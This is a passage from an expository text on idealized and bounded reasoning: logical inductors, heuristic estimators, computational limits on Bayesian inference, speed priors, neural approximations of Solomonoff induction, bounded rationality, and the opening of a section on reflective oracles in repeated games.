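Suppose a share of "the 87,653rd digit is even" costs 70 cents and a share of "the 87,653rd digit is odd" costs 50 cents. The prices add up to $1.20, although exactly one of the sentences is true. A trader sells shares of both sentences when the prices add up to more than $1, and buys shares of both when they add up to less. The number of shares it trades of each is half the difference in dollars. Here the difference is 0.20, so it sells a tenth of a share of each and receives 7 + 5 = 12 cents.

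| World | Received | Owed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "even" is true | 12 cents | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| Only "odd" is true | 12 cents | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| Both are true | 12 cents | 20 cents | −8 cents |
| Neither is true | 12 cents | 0 cents | 12 cents |

The last two worlds stay plausible until the theorem prover establishes that exactly one of the sentences is true. From then on, the trader gains two cents a day whatever the digit is. If the prices never changed, its winnings would grow without limit, so a logical inductor could not keep these prices forever.

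The reasoner uses the trader's rule to correct the prices. Adding the trader's order to each price, with a sale counted as negative, lowers 70 cents to 60 and 50 cents to 40. The prices now add up to $1, so the trader stops. Any other pair of prices that added up to $1 would also have stopped it, because its rule doesn't depend on whether the digit is likely to be even. Suppose a second trader uses the observation that about half the digits of pi are even. It buys 0.5 − p shares of "even" when the price p is below 50 cents, and sells p − 0.5 shares when the price is above. The two traders' combined order is zero only when each sentence is priced at 50 cents. These prices reflect both the first trader's fact about logic and the second's fact about frequencies.

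Traders can profit even from sentences that are never proved or disproved. In an example by Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but prove neither of them. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents each and ten of the second at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once it has been proved that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

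### Prices that depend on trades that depend on prices

Letting traders respond to the same day's prices creates a circularity. One can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys a share of this sentence when the price is below 50 cents, and sells one otherwise, will trade at a profit at every price. At 49 cents, for example, the sentence is true and the share it buys is worth a dollar, while at 50 cents the sentence is false and the share it sells is worthless.

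The theory avoids this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can use prices only to limited precision.

### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The construction combines all possible traders into a single firm and sets prices that the firm cannot beat.

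1. List the traders. Pair every program with every polynomial time limit, and let a program trade only if it writes a valid rule within its limit. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. Give them budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy whose trades shrink whenever necessary to keep its losses within b dollars in every plausible world.
3. Form the firm. The firm adds up the orders of all these copies, after multiplying those of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so the firm deals with only finitely many traders at a time. The most it can lose is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.
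4. Set the prices. Take any set of prices for the sentences the firm trades in, add the firm's order to each price, and cut the result off at zero and one dollar. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that it leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only what already costs a dollar and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. A computer searches through fractions until it finds prices so close to these that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n.

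The firm's gains over all time are less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. If a trader on the list exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would gain without limit. The firm would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that copy's trades and can lose at most $2 on the rest. Since the firm gains less than a dollar, no trader on the list exploits the market.

Solomonoff's prior also combines a weighted list of programs, but each program has to predict the data, whereas a trader can be useful without predicting anything. The first trader in the example above could correct the prices of "even" and "odd" without using the meaning of either word.

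### Coherence in the limit and learning ahead of proof

Most properties of logical inductors are proved by showing that some trader could exploit the market if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high.

The limiting prices obey all the rules of probability. The price of a theorem converges to one dollar, and the price of a refutable sentence converges to zero. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between the two. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a trader that starts with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on the sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it falls below 25, and so on, getting at least one share each time. If the price converged to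 zero, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares in a sentence that might be true while risking only one dollar.

A much simpler program could also be right in the limit, by pricing every sentence at zero and changing the price to one dollar when a proof appears. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and let the nth sentence be that the program prints one of these numbers when given n. Each sentence can be proved by running the program, but if the theorem prover needs 2ⁿ days to do so, the proof of the 50th sentence takes about three trillion years. The theory requires only that the sentences be quick to write, which they are, so the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to one dollar, however slow the program is.

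Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The same holds for relations between sentences. The nth day's prices for "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" on input n come to add up to one dollar, even while nobody can tell which is true. And if a sequence of programs never halts, the price of "the nth program halts within a billion steps" falls to zero, even if no proof shows that they run forever.

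### Calibration

Some mathematical sequences have no pattern that a fast program can find. A possible example is a sequence of digits of pi in which the nth digit is too far out to calculate by day n. If no method available to the traders can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n converges to ten cents. The price of each sentence moves to zero or one dollar after the theorem prover disproves or proves it.

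Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose we go through a sequence of sentences and select the nth sentence if its price on day n is near 80 cents. If the proportion of selected sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. Otherwise, it keeps returning close to 80 per cent but may be far off in between.

An example by Garrabrant and colleagues shows why one should not ask for a stronger guarantee in general. They arrange sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and let the parity of one remote digit of pi decide whether all the sentences in a block are true. A price of 50 cents is right for every sentence whose digit is still unknown. But if the digit for the fourth block is even, all 1,000 sentences in that block are true, so at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences are true and good probabilities look badly calibrated.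 The guarantee is stronger when a fast program can determine whether each sentence is true before the next prediction is due, and the average error then goes to zero.

### Dominance over the universal prior

A logical inductor can also handle ordinary observations. Add to the language a sentence for each observation, such as "the fifth bit is 1", about which the axioms imply nothing. The limiting prices then assign a probability to every finite string of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant C > 0 and every string x,

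limiting price of x ≥ C × M(x)

where M is the universal prior. The limiting prices therefore lose at most a fixed number of bits of logarithmic score to M, and so do nearly as well as any computable process on its own data.

The reverse is false, because for any factor, the limiting prices give some string a probability larger than M's by that factor. They also give positive probability to the bits spelling out a complete and consistent set of answers to the questions of arithmetic, an event to which M gives probability zero. This fits the theorem of Mercier and colleagues, since the limiting prices respect what is provable and so, unlike M, cannot be approximated from below.

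But dominance holds only for the limiting prices, which the reasoner never reaches. To forecast the next bit with them, it would need an unlimited number of days to think between observations. As a predictor, a logical inductor is therefore no more usable than Solomonoff induction.

### Probabilities about its own probabilities

A logical inductor's prices come from a computer program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them, and the inductor can price sentences about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to do this accurately. One such description on day n is "the nth sentence costs between 60 and 70 cents today". As n grows, the price of this description approaches one dollar on days when the nth sentence's price is clearly inside the range, and zero on days when it is clearly outside.

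The hard case is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 80 cents. Emmy, the embedded agent, has the same problem when builders read the map of their road and then choose another route, because the prediction affects the outcome. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the price converges to 80 cents. It eventually gets so close that no fast trader can tell which side it is on, and to such traders it looks 80 per cent likely to be below. Reflective oracles handle similar questions by answering borderline cases at random.

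Emmy also has to decide whether to rely on conclusions that she will reach later. Mathematical proof gives her little help, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a sufficiently strong and consistent system of axioms cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. A logical inductor's current price for a sentence approaches its current expectation of the sentence's future price. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that this alone would not amount to trust. A reasoner could give a sentence 50 per cent today while expecting its future self to be certain of the opposite of the truth, since the two possible errors would still average to 50 per cent.

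They therefore state a stronger property, which logical inductors have. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its future probability for a sentence will be above 95 per cent, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least 95 per cent. The threshold has to be slightly blurred because a sentence can be true exactly when its own future probability is below 50 per cent. Someone who learns that this probability will be 50 per cent or more knows that the sentence is false, and should not defer to the probability.

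For any computable function f, a logical inductor's price on day n for "no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches one dollar as n grows. But its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below a dollar even in the limit, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it. No number of confirmed cases makes the general statement certain, so a logical inductor violates Gaifman's condition. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach probabilities that meet this condition, avoid unjustified certainty and are coherent even in a weak sense. Any computable method with the other two properties therefore shares this apparent defect in learning from examples.

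### Incoherent every day

The theorem of Mercier and colleagues covers any single computable assignment of probabilities, so a logical inductor's prices must break the rules of probability somewhere every day. In the construction above, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day, so infinitely many theorems are wrongly priced at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention that on day 17 "A and B" might cost 12 cents while B alone costs one cent. The probability of A given B is defined as the first price divided by the second, which would be 1,200 per cent, so they cap the ratio at one.

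Only the limiting prices are coherent. They are limit-computable, the easiest level the theorem allows. The other impossibility result does not apply, because the prices follow what is provable rather than what is true.

It is less clear whether this answers the complaint that limits are useless to finite beings. The guarantee about slow programs does cover prices that the reasoner publishes on actual days, but it holds only from some day onwards, and there may be no way to find out which day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of one dollar. If there were such a rule, a computer could decide whether any given sentence is provable. It would search for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price stays within each margin after the day the rule gives. An unprovable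 sentence has a limiting price below one dollar, so its price would eventually fail this check for some margin. No program can decide provability in general, so the rule cannot exist.

The logical induction criterion allows any behaviour over any finite period. If we take a logical inductor and set all its prices to zero on day 23, or for the first million years, it is still a logical inductor. We therefore have to examine a specific algorithm to learn anything about its prices on a given day.

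### What the algorithm would cost

The construction implies only a very loose limit on losses at finite times. The firm gains less than $1 in total and risks at most $2 on its other traders, so the copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of one dollar, this is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. A trader that won two cents a day from an obvious mistake could continue for more than 10³² days before the limit forced the prices to change, though the prices might improve much sooner.

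Setting the prices also takes an enormous amount of computation. If the firm trades in 100 sentences and the search considers only whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ sets of prices to try, and each may need checking against 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They hope the idea will inspire practical methods, as Solomonoff's inspired programs that combine the advice of many predictors.

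Other limits would remain even on a faster computer. A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, so an agent that uses one needs a separate rule for turning prices into decisions. A later theory of bounded inductive agents applies similar bets to that problem. An agent that runs a fixed program must also consider what would happen if the program made a choice that it will not make. Such a choice is mathematically impossible, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear whether a logical inductor answers questions about such impossibilities well. They are also unsure whether it makes good use of old evidence, the problem that interested Garber.

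Second, a logical inductor has no way to direct its computation towards the questions that matter for a decision, which is a serious gap in a theory meant for reasoners with limited time. For example, if Emmy needs the 87,653rd digit of pi by noon, she should calculate only that digit.

### Estimates from arguments

A trader gains influence on the prices by having been right before, but mathematicians often estimate a quantity from an argument about that quantity alone. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed a theory of such estimates in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. Its central object is a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the expression's value. The estimator treats quantities as unrelated until it is given an argument that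 relates them.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, show how this works. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about once in 191 cases. But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Divisibility by three lowers the estimate to one in 127, because x and x + 2 both avoid being multiples of three in one case out of three, whereas unrelated numbers would do so in four cases out of nine. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about one in 145, though none of these arguments proves the estimate.

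This method needs no history of similar questions, whereas a logical inductor has guarantees only for long sequences of sentences, and for a single sentence only in the limit. The Alignment Research Center cares about this difference because it wants to estimate how often a neural network would fail in ways too rare to show up in tests, where there is no track record to learn from.

Logical induction, however, has an exact criterion and an algorithm that provably meets it, whereas Christiano, Neyman and Xu had methods for some special cases but no general estimator. In 2024 they and two colleagues argued that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, much as a logical inductor comes to expect no change in its prices on average. They found it hard to tell whether a given estimator has this property. When they instead required errors to average out to zero over many expressions,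 they ran into obstacles in both problems they studied.

An estimator's output also depends on which arguments people choose to give it. If someone mentioned only that x and x + 2 are both odd or both even, the estimate would be one in 95, about 50 per cent too high. In a market, another trader could profit by betting against that figure, but an estimator needs another safeguard against one-sided arguments.

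## World models under limits on time and memory

Logical inductors are computable, but running one takes far more steps than any real machine could perform. Ordinary Bayesian inference can also take too long, even for an agent that has a true model and knows all its parameters. Some researchers respond by looking for approximations that need less computation than an ideal that ignores such limits. Others ask what an agent should do when thinking itself takes time.

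### A puzzle inside a network

A Bayesian network describes a joint probability distribution by linking each variable to a few others, its parents, and listing the variable's probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables with up to three parents each needs at most 800 numbers, far fewer than a table of every combination of the 100 variables. Calculating with such a compact network can still take a long time, because finding exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, as Gregory Cooper proved in 1990.

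The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and solving it means deciding whether any choice of values for the letters satisfies all of them. In the network, each letter is a fair coin toss, each condition is a variable that depends on its letters, and a final variable is true only when every condition holds. The probability that the final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Computing that probability is therefore at least as hard as solving such puzzles, which is NP-hard.

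Before the agent has observed anything, it can easily estimate the probability of an event by simulating the network 10,000 times and counting how often the event occurs. The estimate is usually within one percentage point. This becomes harder after the agent makes observations, because it has to discard every run that doesn't match them. If one run in a billion matches, the agent needs about a billion runs to get a single one it can use.

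Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no method can avoid this in general, unless NP-hard problems are easy. Suppose a fast method could estimate any conditional probability with an error below 1/2. We could then use it to find a solution to the puzzle, if one exists. We would first estimate the probability that A is true, given that the final variable is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has A true. Otherwise the real probability is below 1, so some solution has A false. We would fix A accordingly, then do the same for B and each remaining letter in turn, keeping the values already fixed.

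Some restrictions make inference easy. If there is only one path between any two variables, an algorithm can pass summaries between neighbours and find the exact answer in time proportional to the size of the network. More generally, the time grows exponentially only with the treewidth, a measure of how far the network is from being a tree. With 100 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 5, exact inference needs at most about 100 tables of 64 entries. Dagum and Luby also found a fast approximation for networks that have few observations and no probabilities close to zero. Variational inference is fast on other networks too, but the size of its error is usually unknown.

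An agent could choose a model that meets one of these restrictions, but the model might then be misspecified. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) analyses a forecaster that searches among such simplified models. The paper treats this search as an approximation to a larger model that the forecaster cannot write out.

### Universal prediction against the clock

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to search all programs for the solution to a problem, provided that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The search runs every program in parallel and gives each ℓ-bit program about 2^(−ℓ) of the time. If an ℓ-bit program finds the solution in t steps, the search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps, or about a billion for a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps.

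Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same idea to prediction in 2002 with the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied a variant in 2016 that gives a program the weight

2^(−ℓ) / t

where t is the number of steps it takes to print the record so far. Doubling the running time therefore lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. If a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols in n² steps, the predictor's total log loss after a million symbols is at most 100 + log₂(10¹²), or about 140 bits. The universal prior's limit is 100 bits however long the sequence is, but a limit that grows this slowly still forces the average error towards zero.

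The same formula also applies to the speculative worry about programs that simulate inhabited universes. In the earlier example, a 60-bit program of this kind outweighed the 100-bit true program. If the simulation takes 10⁴⁰ steps, its running time adds 133 bits, for a total of 193. If the true program takes a billion steps, its running time adds only 30 bits, for a total of 130, so it has far more weight.

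Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that their predictor learns any process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, but that the predictor itself is not computable in polynomial time. This follows from Putnam's argument that a fast predictor would let a fast program generate a sequence it fails to predict. Their general upper bound on the predictor's computing time is doubly exponential. A running time of 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for instance, exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps by the tenth symbol.

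Hutter's AIXItl is an agent that chooses actions using programs of up to l bits, running each for t steps per move. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its reward. AIXItl uses only programs for which it has found a proof, no longer than a fixed length, that they never overestimate their reward. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

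Apart from the initial search for proofs, the computation per move grows like t × 2^l. If l is 50, there are about 10¹⁵ programs, and running each for a million steps would take about 19 minutes per move on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Fifty bits is about six characters of text, so even with this much computation, the agent considers hardly any programs that people would recognise as a strategy.

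### From suffix trees to neural networks

Joel Veness and colleagues made AIXI practical on small problems in 2011 by shrinking its hypothesis class. Their agent predicts with suffix trees, which base the probability of the next bit on the last few bits. Context-tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture of all 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, while updating only six nodes per bit. To plan, the agent samples possible futures instead of summing over all of them. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man from experience alone.

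A tree that looks back one bit would learn to predict the alternating coin, and in the doubling blocks it would learn to repeat the last result. But no tree of fixed depth can learn to predict when a long block will end, because that requires counting.

Neural networks offer a less restricted hypothesis class. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A network with the lowest possible average log loss on such data must give the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture of the programs. It doesn't list any programs when forecasting, because the computation was done during training.

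The team stopped programs after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols and trained each network on 64 million sequences. It compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 6,000 test sequences for each type of data.

- On data from random suffix trees, the largest transformer matched context-tree weighting, which is optimal there. Transformers failed when the sequences were four times as long as in training.
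- On output from random programs, every network had a lower loss than a loose upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss. Losses were higher when the program behind the sequence was longer.
- Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as reversing strings.

The first result is the best evidence that a network can carry out Bayesian mixing, because the right answer is known. In the second, the researchers could not compare the networks with Solomonoff induction itself, and they acknowledge that their results don't guarantee universality.

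Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, fed random characters through randomly initialized networks and trained a transformer on their output. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. On some of Bloem's artificial test data, it did worse than a simple model that counts which characters follow which, although the data was designed to have a better solution.

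Most random programs produce dull output, so a network learning to predict that output can spend most of its training on sequences that teach it little. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second network that learns to write programs. This generator earns a reward when the learning signal from a program's output points in the same direction as the predictor's recent progress. The team first tried rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by adding random bytes.

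Both networks started from random settings and never trained on natural data. The predictor still improved steadily on text, images, speech and music as computing power increased, and much faster than one trained on a fixed universal prior over the same programs. After enough examples, it reversed strings with almost 100 per cent accuracy. The generator found programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas Cowsik and colleagues estimate that sampling from the fixed prior would take more than 53,000 rounds. However, training on artificial grammars gave better results on text and code.

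These models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team chose some training settings based on performance on natural text and DNA. The comparison is still informative. Both methods could in principle produce every program, so the universal prior's coverage of all programs was not enough to make it a good source of training data at this scale.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) moves further from universality. A language model rewrites a program that generates training data, and keeps a rewrite only if it improves learning on a chosen task. On four language and code datasets, the resulting programs beat hand-written and randomly mutated ones.

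### A thousand coin flips in a rare world

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for a trained network, which only approximates the ideal mixture. Suppose that a network's expected total log loss on data from the mixture is only 0.001 bits above the minimum, and that one deterministic world has a prior weight of one in a million and its opening symbols have the same probability under the mixture.

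The network could then give a 50 per cent forecast for each of the next 1,000 symbols after that opening. Each forecast adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening appears once in a million sequences, so the expected loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. But in the rare world, all 1,000 forecasts are useless. The ideal mixture would lose at most about 20 bits there over the whole infinite sequence.

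In general, if the gap is η bits and the world's prior weight is w, the extra squared error can grow like η/w. For a universal prior, this is roughly η × 2^K, where K is the length of the world's shortest program. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible in infinitely many worlds. But the average extra error, with worlds weighted by the prior, is at most 0.7η. A network can therefore score well on a broad benchmark and badly in a particular world. This matters to Emmy, the embedded agent, because she lives in only one world.

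The choice of universal machine also matters more for approximate predictors. In Li and Teng's bound, a 10-bit translator between two machines can multiply the effect of the approximation gap by 4¹⁰, or about a million, as well as adding the usual constant. This is an upper limit, and the actual effect may be much smaller. If designers know in advance which family of worlds is important, they can protect it by giving it a fixed share of the training data, since the bound then depends on that share.

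### Computable Bayesians

A more philosophical line of work keeps exact Bayesian updating but requires the agent's prior to be computable. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that this requirement makes the theory more realistic while keeping it general.

*Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses the approach to answer sceptical objections such as Belot's charge of arrogance. It builds on the trio's 2024 result that, for agents with computable priors, the sequences that guarantee convergence are exactly the algorithmically random ones, which pass every test of a certain computable kind for being typical of the agent's prior.

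For example, an agent that is certain a coin is fair expects half of all tosses to be heads in the long run. If every toss lands tails, the agent stays wrong forever, but a simple program that counts heads can show that this sequence is atypical of a fair coin. Failures of convergence are therefore confined to worlds that are atypical under the agent's own prior. This helps explain the agent's confidence, but it gives the agent no reason to think that the actual world is typical of its prior, which is a form of the realizability problem.

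Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* examines agents that predict deterministic sequences. If some computable learner can learn to predict every sequence in a class, then so can some computable Bayesian. But in general this Bayesian cannot become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees, and cannot use a prior that includes everything it knows about the class. Low confidence affects decisions, because an agent that is always right but only 51 per cent sure would refuse to risk two dollars on its prediction to win one.

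Computability is also a weak limit on resources. AIXItl is computable even when l is 10,000.

### The best program for a machine

A closer approximation to the ideal can be a worse choice. Suppose a machine can sort letters by two methods. The first takes one second per letter and is right 80 per cent of the time, and the second takes three seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. If there is always a letter waiting, the first method sorts 2,880 letters correctly in an hour and the second only 1,140. If a letter arrives every three seconds, the first sorts 960 correctly and the second still sorts 1,140. Which method is better depends on the machine's speed and its environment.

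Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built this into a definition of rationality in 1995. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine can run has a higher expected utility in the given class of environments. The definition places no requirements on individual thoughts or beliefs. It also avoids an endless regress in which an agent must think about how long to think, and then about how long to think about that.

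Finding the best program is usually too hard, so they also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. For example, if a method needs to know its deadline in advance but the deadline is unknown, the machine can run the method with a budget of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, and keep the last finished answer. If the deadline comes just before 15 seconds, the eight-second run is incomplete but the four-second answer is ready. As long as more time never makes the method's answers worse, the last finished answer is at least as good as the one the method would have found with a quarter of the available time. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

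The definition gives "the best that this machine can do" an exact meaning, which approximations to AIXI do not. But someone still has to know the class of environments and find the program. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that this moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may face the same difficulties.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

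Oesterheld and colleagues instead set a standard for an agent that learns from a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses one option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward, and it need not describe the rest of the world. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward is higher than the agent's estimate.

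A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions.

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis by following its advice. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in those tests minus the total it promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

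Suppose that in each round the agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must then be at least 0.6 too. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it can achieve that only by almost always taking the certain option. If the certain option pays 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 builds up a good record, and the agent learns to bet.

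The agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 but earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon has too little wealth to bid as much. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it eventually gets another chance. This agent tests promises by acting on them, whereas AIXItl requires a proof that a program does not overstate its reward.

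As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit. In an example allowance scheme from the paper, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If another hypothesis reliably bids 0.5, hypothesis 100 needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds to save enough to outbid it, even if its advice is excellent. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also satisfies the theory's requirements and shortens the wait to about six million rounds. The criterion doesn't rank one scheme above the other, although only the second could matter to a real agent.

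The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Some excess is unavoidable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a time limit cannot itself run within that limit. Like AIXI, such an agent is therefore missing from its own hypothesis class. This does less harm here, because a simple hypothesis can make reliable promises about a world too complex for it to describe.

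The inductive agent can also handle a choice whose rewards depend on its own program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its program could not consistently choose the better option, because whichever it chose, the other would give more. The inductive agent tests the second option, gets a reward of 0, and learns to choose the first almost every time.

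The theory covers only part of what a world model must do. The agent estimates the reward of the option it chooses in the current round, but it need not predict its observations or how its choice will affect later rounds. Because it aims only at the current reward, it may take a small gain that ruins every later decision. The guarantees in games are also weak. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle into a pattern that gives each barely more than the one point per round they would get from mutual defection.

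## Reflective oracles: predictors that can predict each other

Oesterheld and colleagues' inductive agents can play against each other because neither needs a full description of its opponent. A Bayesian agent's guarantees, however, depend on realizability, which means that the truth is among its hypotheses. If the world contains a second learner, the true hypothesis must fully describe how that learner chooses. Each learner's way of choosing depends on its beliefs about the other, so it is not obvious that both can have the truth among their hypotheses. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that makes this possible.

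### Two learners and one class

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play a game whose rules they know. As Kosoy and Pathak describe the problem, each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class and wants a strategy that does well against every member of that class. But such a strategy may lie outside the class, and if Alice then adopts it, Bob's assumption about her is false.

This happens easily in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, Alice wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2012, first published in 2001) gives an example in which each player believes that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. If Bob has shown three heads and two tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 4/7, so Alice plays heads with certainty. Bob reasons about Alice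 in the same way, so neither is tossing a coin and both are wrong about the other.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players learn to predict each other if each gives the other's actual strategy a positive prior probability and plays a best response to its own beliefs. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Some small classes do satisfy this condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, let strategy number t cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and defect from then on. If Alice is sure that Bob will start defecting in round 100, her best response is to start in round 99, which is another strategy in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class no longer satisfies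 the condition after adding just tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected first may now want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, and no strategy in the enlarged class cooperates again after defecting first.

### Why larger classes looked impossible

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, players' beliefs cannot meet three conditions at once: the players learn to predict every strategy they anticipate, anticipate a rich enough variety of strategies, and anticipate each other's best responses. For example, suppose Alice's best response in matching pennies is a rule without randomness. A rich set of anticipated strategies would include Bob using her rule with heads and tails swapped, which beats her in every round. But Alice would learn to predict Bob's strategy and then abandon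 her rule, so the rule was not her best response.

Requiring that players can learn every anticipated strategy may be too strict. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that optimal play be learnable. This is possible in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games, where players gain by making compatible choices.

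Foster and Young's theorem concerns players who do not know each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner one of four snacks, depending on which sides the coins show, and neither player knows the other's tastes. A rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose the first ten rounds lead Bob to expect heads from Alice with probability 0.127. He is indifferent only if his utilities for the four outcomes satisfy an equation containing that number. If his utilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of this is zero.

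So both players choose a side for certain. If both also predicted well, Alice would match Bob's choice and Bob would show the opposite of hers, which cannot both happen. This argument covers players who care only about the current round. The full theorem covers players who plan ahead, whatever their beliefs and methods of learning. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. The long-run share of heads may still look like an equilibrium to an outside observer.

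### An oracle that can toss a coin

Alice might try to predict Bob by running his program. If his program also runs hers, neither run ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces these simulations with an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may toss coins and consult the same device. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle follows three rules.

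1. If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
2. If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

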